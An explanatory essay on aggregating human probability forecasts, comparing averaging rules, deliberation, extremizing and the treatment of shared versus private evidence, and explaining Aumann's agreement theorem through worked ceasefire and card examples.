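# Averaging forecasts or exchanging reasons: how to combine the judgments of forecasters who disagree

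## Two ways to combine forecasts that disagree

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgment to assign probabilities to future events. Organisations turn to it when hard data are scarce, which is also why expert opinion is valuable in risk analysis, according to Clemen and Winkler's *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (1999). *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, reports that political scientists, infrastructure planners and volcanologists have all used formal procedures to collect expert opinions. Forecasters who are asked the same question usually give different answers, and whoever asked them has to decide what to do with those answers.

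Suppose two forecasters with good records, Ines and Tomas, are asked whether two warring states will sign a ceasefire by 31 December. They study the question separately, and Ines answers 57% and Tomas 40%. A minister who needs one number could average the two and get 48.5%. She could also put Ines and Tomas in touch and ask them why they differ. Perhaps only Ines knows that both delegations have booked rooms in the same Geneva hotel, or only Tomas noticed that a temporary truce will not count. Or perhaps they know the same things and read the question the same way, and the 17-point gap is random variation of the kind that would appear if either of them answered again next week.

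Averaging is a form of *mechanical aggregation*, in which a fixed formula combines the stated probabilities and the forecasters have no contact. *Deliberation* is any exchange of reasons or evidence before the forecasters give their final numbers. Researchers also call these "mathematical" and "behavioural" aggregation, though Hanea and colleagues use "behavioural" only for discussion that aims for consensus, and people can deliberate without trying to agree.

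Many procedures mix averaging with some exchange between forecasters. In those with the least exchange, forecasters see one another's numbers without any reasons and may revise their own. The Delphi method usually adds written reasons, which a facilitator shares anonymously. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hanea and colleagues tested, adds direct discussion. Each participant answers alone, sees the others' answers, discusses the differences on a message board or face to face, and then gives a second, anonymous estimate. The organisers average these second estimates. *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, describes a similar variation called "estimate-talk-estimate". All of these procedures use a formula to produce the final number, so people who favour discussion still need to choose a formula.

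### Odds and evidence

The arithmetic is easier in odds than in probabilities. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a 50% chance has odds of 1. Ines's 57% is odds of 0.57/0.43, or 1.33, and Tomas's 40% is odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67.

By Bayes' rule, new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Suppose Tomas, whose forecast is 40%, now hears about the hotel. He estimates that delegations would book rooms like this in 60% of cases where a signing follows and in 30% of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 2, so his odds rise from 0.67 to 1.33 and his probability from 40% to 57%.

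So one fairly weak fact is enough to explain the whole gap. If the two forecasters disagree only because of the hotel, a two-minute conversation brings both to 57%, while the average is 48.5%, a number neither would give with all the evidence. If instead Ines misread the question and would otherwise have said 40%, the conversation brings both to 40%. The average is a good answer mainly when the 17-point gap is noise.

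*Log odds* are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into a sum. In natural logarithms, Tomas starts at −0.41, the hotel adds 0.69, and he ends at 0.28, which is 57% again. Pieces of evidence add up on this scale if they are independent of each other given the outcome. Log odds also show how misleading percentage points can be. Going from 50% to 51% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, while going from 0.001% to 1%, a step of about the same size in points, takes a ratio of about 1,000.

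### The linear pool, the median and the geometric pool

Three formulas are common in the literature. The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, Σwᵢpᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are usually equal. The *median* is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. The *geometric pool* is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. For Ines and Tomas, the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 1.33 × 0.67, or 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 48.5%.

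All three rules therefore give the minister the same answer to a tenth of a point. They give different answers when the forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, as forecasts of rare catastrophes often do.

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Median | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57%, 40% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| 10%, 0.1% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10%, 0.001% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 0.11% |
| 10%, 1%, 0.001% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.22% |
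| 50%, 1%, 0.001% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 0.46% |

With forecasts of 10% and 0.001%, the linear pool is nearly fifty times the geometric one. The linear pool depends almost entirely on the highest forecast. If the lower forecast drops from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean falls by only 0.05 percentage points, while the geometric pool falls tenfold. The geometric pool has the opposite weakness, since a single forecast of 0% makes it zero whatever everyone else thinks. Extreme forecasts in either direction don't move the median as long as the middle forecast stays the same, so it protects against cranks but also excludes what a well-informed outlier knows.

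The geometric pool uses odds instead of raw probabilities so that the chances of rain and no rain add up to 100%. *Aggregating forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes one forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain and another who gives 99%. Their odds are 4:1 and 99:1, and the geometric mean of those odds corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain. The geometric means of the raw probabilities would be 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which do not add up to 100%.

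Writers disagree about which rule should be the default. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool with an example in which two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the listener has no idea which of them to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric pool gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that expert, then the correct answer is 5.5%, which is half of 1% plus half of 10%.

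An argument for the geometric pool is that it gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both learn a new fact and agree that its likelihood ratio is 2. The geometric pool gives 6.3% in either order, while the linear pool gives slightly different answers, 10.1% if they update first and 10.4% if they pool first. A group that uses the geometric pool thus responds to new evidence as a single consistent reasoner would. Even so, the linear pool suits cases where one believes that one expert is right and the other is wrong, and the geometric pool is more natural where one believes that each has part of the truth.

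### Keeping score

Researchers who compare such methods most often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. This is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the other). If the ceasefire comes, Ines's score is (1 − 0.57)² + (0 − 0.43)², or 0.37, and Tomas's is 0.72. If it does not come, she gets 0.65 and he gets 0.32. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.5. Some studies count only one of the two squares, which halves every figure, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

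It takes many questions to separate skill from luck. Even if 40% was exactly the right probability, Ines would outscore Tomas on this question four times in ten. The largest effort to ask enough questions was a tournament that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began in 2011. Five university teams competed over four years. Hanea and colleagues recount that thousands of forecasters made more than a million forecasts on hundreds of geopolitical, economic and military questions.

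At the end of each year, the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put its most accurate volunteers, roughly the top 2%, to work together in teams. These *superforecasters* are generalists, chosen for their record on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Hanea and colleagues tried the same idea on a small scale in their own IARPA team. They grouped the previous year's best participants together without telling them that the group was special. It scored better than the other groups in each year they ran it, but the differences were not statistically significant.

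### What each route has going for it

The basic case for averaging is that errors cancel. We can treat each forecast as the number that the evidence warrants plus a personal error. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, some forecasters will be too high and others too low, and the typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters. If one person's typical error is 10 points, the mean of four forecasts has a typical error of 5 points, and the mean of a hundred has a typical error of 1. This reduction depends largely on independence. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because everybody read the same misleading newspaper, the mean of a hundred forecasts is still off by about 7 points.

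Part of the benefit of averaging requires no assumptions. The linear pool of Ines and Tomas scores 0.53 if there is a ceasefire and 0.47 if there is none, while the average of their separate scores is 0.545 and 0.485 respectively. Because the Brier score squares the errors, the mean forecast scores better than the members do on average, whatever happens, and its advantage grows as their forecasts move further apart. The mean cannot beat the best member on a single yes-or-no question, because that member's forecast lies nearest to what happened, but it can over several questions. If one forecaster gives two events 90% and 50%, the other gives them 50% and 90%, and both events happen, each forecaster's scores add up to 0.52, while the mean, at 70% both times, totals 0.36. Dietz, Gu and colleagues found substantial improvement from averaging only a handful of real judges.

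A forecaster who ought to say 98% can err upwards by at most 2 points but downwards by up to 98, so errors near the ends of the scale cannot cancel evenly. Baron, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, show that random error tends to push the mean towards 50%, but not the median. This is one of their reasons for extremizing, which means moving a pooled probability away from 50%.

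Averaging also takes little effort, an outsider can check it, and nobody can dominate the formula. In a meeting, according to the OTexts chapter, senior or forceful members can exert undue influence, others may say nothing, and even the seating plan may affect the result. Meetings also tend to generate enthusiasm, according to the chapter, which leads to optimism and overconfidence.

None of this helps if the forecasters disagree because they know different things. INSEAD's *Making the crowd wiser* describes averaging as a tool for reducing error, and it suits cases where all the experts use the same information and differ only through noise. All three formulas give a number between the lowest and highest forecasts, no matter how much the forecasters know collectively. Discussion can produce a forecast outside that range, because people who pool their evidence may find that it supports a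 more extreme forecast than any of them made alone. It can also expose mistakes, such as a misread deadline, that an average would include at full weight.

There is some evidence that this happens. In the IDEA groups, most participants' average Brier scores improved between the first estimate and the second, and those who posted and read the most tended to be the most accurate. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so a second look at the question might alone explain the gain. The link between activity and accuracy is not decisive either, because diligent people probably both post more and forecast better. Participants also grew more confident after the exchange, but their confidence was not reliably related to accuracy.

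### Agreement, accuracy and understanding

People recommend discussion for different reasons. Some want agreement, because a panel's forecast is easier to act on when its members agree. Agreement is easy to measure, but it can be worthless. If Ines and Tomas split the difference out of politeness, their forecasts will match even though neither has learned anything. Hanea and colleagues make the same point about Delphi panels, whose members may converge over several rounds without becoming more accurate. IDEA deliberately does not aim for consensus.

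Accuracy is a separate question that only outcomes can settle. The wait is short for a forecast of a ceasefire by December, but longer than most careers for a forecast of a catastrophe this century.

It can also be useful to understand which facts, assumptions or habits of judgment make forecasters disagree, even if none of them changes their forecast. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who worked on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, compares forecasts of existential risks with the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. He wants to track how people's beliefs about the risks change, and how their expectations about which policies would work change with them.

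The 2024 US presidential election is a good example of what an explanation adds. That July, two well-known statistical models disagreed, one giving even odds and the other giving the Republicans a three-in-four chance. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had helped to create both, wrote in *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024) that they used the same information in different ways. In September, with Kamala Harris now the Democratic candidate, FiveThirtyEight's model gave her a 55% chance of winning and Nate Silver's gave her 35%. MNI's *President Race On Knife-Edge Ahead Of Harris-Trump Debate* gave one reason for the gap, which was that Silver's model deducted more for the temporary lift candidates get in the polls from their party's convention.

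The two forecasts averaged 45%. Someone who knew about the deduction could also expect much of the gap to close as the convention receded, even if neither forecaster persuaded the other. Beaumont (2024) reported in *Kamala Harris the slight favourite to win US election* that the models stood at 59% and 56% by 30 September.

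## Shared and independent evidence: what an average miscounts

The two election models used the same information in different ways, but Ines and Tomas may differ because each knows something the other doesn't. In that case, the average of their forecasts can be far from what their combined evidence supports. *Shared evidence* is evidence that everyone in the group has, while *private evidence* is held by only one or some of the forecasters. An average gives shared evidence its full weight but dilutes private evidence, more so as the group grows.

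Log odds show why. Assume that the forecasters have a *common prior*, meaning that they would all give the same probability if they had the same evidence. Let b be the log odds before anyone has looked at the particular case. Let s be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the shared evidence, and let x₁ to xₙ be the same for the private evidence of forecasters 1 to n. If the private items are independent of each other and of the shared evidence given the outcome, the logarithms add up:

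- Forecaster i's log odds are b + s + xᵢ.
- The log odds on all the evidence are b + s + (x₁ + … + xₙ).
- The average of the forecasters' log odds is b + s + (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n.

The prior and the shared evidence are the same in all three lines, but the average gives each private item only 1/n of its proper weight. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) describes the geometric pool as the forecast of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's evidence. He then asks why anyone would average the evidence instead of adding it.

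### The ceasefire forecast in full

Suppose one in ten comparable wars reached a ceasefire in a similar period, so the prior odds are 1:9. Ines and Tomas have both read that the two presidents endorse the same draft agreement, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Only Ines has seen satellite pictures of one army pulling back its artillery, which have a ratio of 4. Only Tomas has seen the United Nations advertise for ceasefire monitors, which has a ratio of 2.

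| Evidence or method | Odds | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.11 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Prior and shared evidence | 0.33 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Ines | 1.33 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| Tomas | 0.67 | −0.41 | 40% |
| Geometric pool | 0.94 | −0.06 | 48.5% |
| All the evidence, each item once | 2.67 | 0.98 | 72.7% |
| Both forecasts treated as independent | 8.00 | 2.08 | 88.9% |

The linear pool is also about 48.5%. Someone with all the evidence would say 72.7%, which is higher than either forecast. Tomas would have said 25% without the advertisement, so his 40% is evidence for a ceasefire even though it is lower than Ines's 57%. If Ines knows he would have said 25%, hearing his forecast should make her more confident. If the two of them talk, both should end up at 72.7%. The evidence justifies this shift, though an observer might mistake it for the drift towards extremes that discussion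 sometimes causes without any new evidence.

The last row shows the opposite mistake. Ines has moved from odds of 1:9 to 4:3, a factor of 12, and Tomas has moved from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6. If the minister treats these as independent updates, she multiplies the prior odds by 72 and gets 8:1, or 88.9%. But the draft agreement contributed a factor of 3 to both updates, so she has counted the step from 10% to 25% twice. Dividing by 3 corrects the odds to 2.67:1.

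Both errors grow with the size of the group. If ten forecasters have all read about the draft agreement, and each also has one private item with a ratio of 2, all ten put the probability of a ceasefire at 40%, and any average of their forecasts is also 40%. If the ten items are different and independent, the combined odds are 1/3 × 2¹⁰, or 341 to one, which is a probability of 99.7%. If instead all ten saw the same advertisement, 40% is correct, and multiplying their ten updates would give odds of 6.7 million to one.

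### When averaging loses nothing

If nobody has private evidence, all the x's are zero and every forecaster should say b + s. Any differences are noise, such as a slip in arithmetic or a habit of rounding up. Dividing by n helps here because it shrinks independent errors, but when forecasters do have private evidence, it shrinks that evidence in the same way.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that pure noise is a poor description of most groups. It would mean that all the forecasters are trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes. They think differences in information, including differences in how people use the same information, often matter more. Two people who follow the same campaign speech can come away with different evidence if one pays attention to the content and the other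 to the audience. So forecasters who share a reading list may still have private evidence.

### How many forecasters a group is worth

Errors that the forecasters have in common do not cancel. We can measure how much this costs if all the forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. If the variance of one forecaster's error is σ², the variance of the average of n forecasts is σ²(1 + (n−1)r)/n. The average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent forecasters:

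m = n/(1 + (n−1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of forecasters is worth at most two independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

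Clemen and Winkler (1985) present this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and call the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, also find that an extra expert usually adds very little information when his opinion is correlated with those of the existing experts. Two people with independent errors are worth slightly more than a hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, so an organiser with a limited budget should look for forecasters with different sources before she looks for more forecasters.

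The value of r is hard to know. Broomell and Budescu (2009) point out in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that agreement between experts varies a lot from one field to another, so a correlation measured among weather forecasters may be a poor estimate of the correlation among diplomats. Agreement is also not the same as correlated error, because accurate forecasters agree too. Estimating r directly requires a record of forecasts on questions with known answers.

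The effective number only describes how precise an average is. To correct for the private evidence that averaging dilutes, the minister has to move the average itself.

### Extremizing

Extremizing is the usual correction. Baron and colleagues use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled probability and a is a number chosen in advance. The formula multiplies the log odds by a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and if a is 2.43, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 89%.

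Their first reason for extremizing was that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%. The second is that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. A forecaster whose few facts all point to a ceasefire may still say only 60%, since the facts she hasn't seen could point the other way. Her caution is reasonable, and her forecasts may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she gives 60% happen 60% of the time. But if many forecasters say 60% based on different facts, someone who knew this could be much more confident than any of them.

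Under the assumptions of Baron and colleagues, the median removes the first effect but not the second, so it helps to separate these two reasons. They looked for the best value of a on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the IARPA tournament. For each question, they split the forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half by their self-ratings.

| Forecasters and pool | Best a | Brier score without extremizing | Brier score with extremizing |
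|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved the median too, so the scale effect cannot fully explain the benefit. The less expert half needed more extremizing, which makes sense if they thought they were missing more information. On the model's assumptions, the medians imply that the more expert half stated log odds about 56% as large as the group's information justified, and the less expert half about 43%.

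These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose *a* using the same questions on which they measured the scores. Their model also assumes that errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the best available forecast. Overconfidence reduces the amount of extremizing needed, and they mention other data in which the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

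#### Away from what?

In the ceasefire example, this formula makes the answer worse. The pooled forecast of 48.5% is just below 50%, so an a of 2.43 lowers it to 46.4%, further from the 72.7% that the full evidence supports. The formula assumes that someone with no evidence would forecast 50%, but in this example they would forecast 10%. Baron and colleagues used 50% because some of their questions, such as which party would win an election, had no natural "yes" or "no" side.

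*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as a move directly away from a prior probability. Satopää and Ungar (2015) similarly propose moving a weighted average away from the marginal mean, the forecast one would make before hearing from any forecaster. They argue that a weighted average does not behave as if it combined the forecasters' information.

With 10% as the starting point, the adjustment goes in the right direction, but the minister still has to decide how large to make it. The pooled log odds are 2.14 above the prior. Multiplying that distance by 1.49 gives 72.7%. Doubling it gives 88.9%, but treats the two forecasts as independent. Neyman notes that multiplying by the number of forecasters is exactly right when their evidence is independent given the outcome. Real evidence usually overlaps a lot, so the factor should usually be much smaller. He reports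 that a factor of 2 has worked well on real forecasts, however many forecasters there are. That is a modest correction for a panel of a hundred, but it assumes that the evidence of a panel of two doesn't overlap at all.

#### Estimating the overlap

Satopää and colleagues try to derive the factor from a model instead of choosing it by trial and error. They imagine a large pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of a fraction δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The model starts from a prior of 50%. It uses probits, which convert probabilities into positions on a normal curve and behave much like log odds. The average probit should be multiplied by

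γ√(1−δ)/√(1−γδ), where γ = n/(1 + (n−1)λ)

Here γ has the same formula as Clemen and Winkler's effective number, with overlap in place of correlation. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence, and their forecasts average 70% on the probit scale. If their evidence overlaps completely, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. If half of it overlaps, the combined forecast should be 77%, and if none of it overlaps, it should be 92%.

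The model can estimate δ and λ from a single set of forecasts because better-informed forecasts tend to be further from 50% and forecasters with overlapping evidence tend to give similar numbers. Satopää and colleagues tried the model on 123 questions that 44 superforecasters answered in the second year of the tournament. The Brier score, counting only one of the two squared errors, was 0.132 for the linear pool, 0.128 for the geometric pool and 0.123 for their model. They present this as a simple demonstration, not a thorough test.

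However, similar forecasts are only weak evidence of shared information. Ten forecasters who reach 40% from ten different facts give the same numbers as ten who read the same article, so the model would tend to treat the first group's evidence as shared too. It also assumes that all forecasters have the same amount of information and that every pair has the same overlap.

Discussion also changes the right amount of extremizing. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, which they attribute to the members knowing a lot and working together, so that each forecast already includes most of the group's evidence. A factor that worked for isolated forecasters could therefore badly overshoot once they start talking. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also cautions that extremizing adds a number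 the analyst is free to choose.

### Asking forecasters to predict each other

The minister could calculate the right answer exactly if she also knew what probability someone with only the shared evidence would give, which is 25%. In log odds, Ines is 1.39 above that baseline and Tomas is 0.69 above it. Adding both distances to the baseline of −1.10 counts each private item in full and the draft agreement only once, and gives 0.98, or 72.7%.

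The organiser can't observe the shared baseline, but the forecasters know something about it. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of the average estimate that the others will give. A forecaster with private evidence should expect the others' estimates to be closer to the shared baseline than her own. If the actual average is higher than the average prediction, the private evidence probably points upwards, and the organiser should move the forecast up. Palley and Soll call this *pivoting*. In its simplest form, the organiser adds the gap between the two averages to the actual average.

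In the ceasefire example, suppose that pictures like Ines's appear in 60% of cases where a signing follows and 15% of cases where none does, while advertisements like the one Tomas saw appear in 60% and 30% respectively. Ines knows what kind of evidence Tomas looks for but not whether he found any. He will forecast 40% if he did and 16% if he did not. Given her own forecast, she thinks there is a 47% chance that he did, so she predicts 27% for him. By the same reasoning, Tomas predicts 28% for Ines.

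The average prediction is 27.6%, and the actual average is 48.6%. Adding the 21-point gap to the actual average gives 69.5%, close to the correct 72.7%. The result is this close partly by luck, because the ideal adjustment depends on the number of forecasters and on how their evidence divides between shared and private. But the adjustment is in the right direction, and the minister did not need to know the prior or the likelihood ratios to make it. If Ines and Tomas had only shared evidence and knew it, each would predict that the other's forecast matched their own, so there would be no gap and the average would not change.

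Palley and Soll found in experiments that pivoting can clearly outperform the simple average. The method is still mechanical, because the forecasters never communicate, but unlike an ordinary forecast, it requires them to know which of their evidence is private and to have a reasonable idea of what others will conclude from the rest. People who assume everyone thinks as they do will predict an average close to their own number, which hides the private evidence the method is supposed to find.

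### Pooling rules for shared and private information

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction by asking what properties a pooling rule should have. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), Dietrich and List compare linear and geometric pooling with *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging them and can include a correction for a common prior. They argue that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure, since it gives everyone a say, but not as a way to find the best-supported probability. The choice between the other two depends on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information.

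If both Ines and Tomas learn a new fact with a likelihood ratio of 2, the geometric pool doubles the odds, as it should, while multiplicative pooling counts the fact twice and quadruples them. If only Ines learns it, the pooled odds should still double, because the group has still gained one fact of that strength. Multiplicative pooling does double them, but the geometric pool multiplies them by only 1.41, the square root of 2.

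Most groups have both shared and independent information, and neither pooling rule gives the right answer for them. In the ceasefire example, geometric pooling gives 48.5%, and multiplicative pooling, with the correction for a prior of 10%, gives 88.9%. The right answer is between the two, and to find it the minister needs to know which information the forecasters share.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn, Hitchcock and Velasco, 2016) considers how one person should respond to learning another's *credence*, or degree of belief. Suppose a doctor is 97% sure that a dose is safe, and an equally competent colleague is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%. But if the colleague checked independently, her judgment should make the first doctor more confident, an effect the paper calls *synergy*. The paper's simplest rule, Upco, multiplies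 one person's odds by the other's, which here gives odds of 776 to 1, or 99.9%.

Upco requires the two opinions to be independent given the outcome, and it treats 50% as neutral. If both doctors relied on the same laboratory result, the second opinion adds little and the average is more sensible. The neutral point matters just as much. For Ines and Tomas, Upco gives 47% because it treats Tomas's 40% as evidence against a ceasefire. But he would have said 25% on the shared evidence alone, so his 40% is evidence in favour of one. A second opinion below 50% can therefore justify raising a forecast that is already above 50%, if the person giving that opinion started lower.

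### The same numbers with different evidence

No formula for combining forecasts can detect whether the forecasters share evidence, as a coin example from Satopää and colleagues shows. A coin is drawn at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and two forecasters have to say how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each sees a flip that comes up heads, and each correctly answers 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts and the prior are identical in both cases.

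In a similar example from Neyman, two forecasters predict whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's probability of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Each forecaster sees one flip today, which comes up heads, and again says 2/3. The combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips.

The two answers for separate flips differ because the flips are evidence about different things. Once we know whether the coin in the basket is two-headed, one flip carries no further information about the other, so adding the log odds is exactly right and gives 4/5. In Neyman's example, knowing tomorrow's result does not settle the coin's bias, so today's two flips are still related and adding would overstate the evidence. Forecasters can therefore have separate observations without being independent in the sense the formula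 requires. Two forecasts of 2/3 with a prior of 1/2 might call for a combined forecast of 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5.

Sometimes the forecasts themselves contain no useful information. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who each flip a fair coin in private. The event happens if their flips differ. After seeing their own flips, both still forecast 50%, so they agree, and every average of their forecasts is 50%. Extremizing changes nothing because the forecast is already at the prior, and asking them to predict each other produces two more answers of 50%. If they tell each other how their coins landed, they both know the outcome.

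## The agreement theorem: why ideal reasoners should converge

Ines and Tomas would both arrive at 72.7% if they told each other everything they had seen. They could also get there by exchanging only probabilities, as long as each knows what kind of evidence the other looks for. Ines hears Tomas's forecast of 40%. He would have said 16% without the advertisement for ceasefire monitors, so she infers that he saw it, doubles her odds and answers 72.7%. Tomas works out that she must have seen the artillery pull back, and he gives the same answer.

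In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior cannot disagree about the probability of an event if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Researchers have since studied how long the two must talk before they agree, and whether the probability they agree on reflects their combined information.

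### The theorem and its premises

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers two people and one event. The theorem has three premises:

1. **A common prior.** Before either person learns anything, both assign the same probability to every possible state of the world.
2. **Bayesian updating.** Each person then learns something and conditions the prior on it. The result is that person's *posterior* probability for the event.
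3. **Common knowledge of the posteriors.** Both people know both posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

The two posteriors must then be equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that when they came across the paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. The result is hard to accept largely because it assumes common knowledge, which is a far stronger condition than each person knowing what the other thinks.

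### Knowledge as a partition

A card game illustrates Aumann's model. Someone draws a card at random from nine numbered 1 to 9. Ines learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tomas learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is the 9. They want to know the probability that the card is a 3 or a 4. In fact it is a 1.

The nine cards are the states of the world, and the groups are *cells*. Each person's cells form a *partition*, so every state belongs to exactly one of them. People cannot tell apart the states in their own cell, and they know a fact if it holds in every state of that cell. When all states are equally likely, a person's posterior is the fraction of states in their cell where the event happens. Ines's cell, 1–3, contains one of the two winning cards, so her posterior is 1/3. Tomas's cell, 1–4, contains both, so his is 1/2.

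They disagree even though each knows the other's posterior. Ines knows that any card from 1 to 3 puts Tomas in the cell 1–4, where his posterior is 1/2. Tomas knows that Ines is in the cell 1–3 or 4–6, and her posterior is 1/3 in either. But Tomas cannot rule out a 4. If the card were a 4, Ines would be in the cell 4–6 and could not rule out a 5 or a 6, which would give Tomas a posterior of 0. So Tomas does not know that Ines knows his posterior, and the posteriors are not common knowledge. Aumann makes the same point with a four-state example.

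A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that one can reach from the true state by a series of moves, each to a state in the same cell of either person. From card 1, Tomas's cell leads to 4, Ines's then leads to 5 and 6, Tomas's to 7 and 8, and Ines's to 9. Every card can be reached, so before anyone speaks, Ines and Tomas have no common knowledge about the card beyond the rules of the game.

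### The proof

The set of all states reachable from the true one consists of whole cells of Ines's partition, and also of whole cells of Tomas's. If it is common knowledge that Ines's posterior is q₁, then the event has probability q₁ within each of her cells in the set, and therefore within the set as a whole. Likewise, if it is common knowledge that Tomas's posterior is q₂, the event has probability q₂ within the same set. The event can have only one probability there, so q₁ = q₂.

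In the same way, if every row in a classroom is one-third girls, the whole class is one-third girls. The columns then can't all be half girls, because that would make the class half girls.

Aumann argues that the proof does not need a separate assumption that each person knows the other's partition, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information in it.

### How a conversation produces agreement

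The theorem describes two people whose posteriors have already become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how they can reach that point. If two people with a common prior and finitely many cells take turns announcing their posteriors, and each updates on each announcement by the other, they always end with the same posterior. In the card game, this takes four announcements.

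| Announcement | Cards it rules out, and why | Cards left |
|---|---|---|
| Ines says 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Tomas says 1/2 | 5 and 6, because he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Ines says 1/3 again | 4, because she would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| Tomas says 1/3 | None | 1–3 |

Ines's second answer is the same as her first, yet it changes Tomas's mind. If the card had been a 4, she would have started in the cell 4–6. Tomas's 1/2 would then have ruled out 5 and 6, and she would have known that the card was a 4. By saying 1/3 again, she reveals that his answer did not help her, so the card must be a 1, 2 or 3. Tomas already knew that her first answer would be 1/3, but not that she would repeat it after hearing his.

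Ines and Tomas reach agreement by each asking what the other must have seen to hold that number. Tomas moves all the way to Ines's number, and she stays where she is. If they had split the difference, they would have met at 5/12, or about 42%, a probability that no combination of their evidence supports. If the card had been a 4, both would have ended at 100%, with Ines jumping there from 33% after hearing Tomas say 50%. A post on LessWrong, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, contrasts this process with haggling in a market. The theorem doesn't describe people who reason in other ways.

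How far each person should move depends on how much evidence the other's forecast could be based on. Aumann imagines a coin of unknown bias, as in Neyman's example. Two people toss it once each, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their forecasts of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these forecasts, each infers the other's result and moves to 1/2.

If each had tossed the coin four times, and one had seen three heads while the other saw only one, their forecasts would also have been 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may have reason to give more weight to their own forecast. They might still disagree after one exchange, in which case they would need to announce their revised forecasts and update again.

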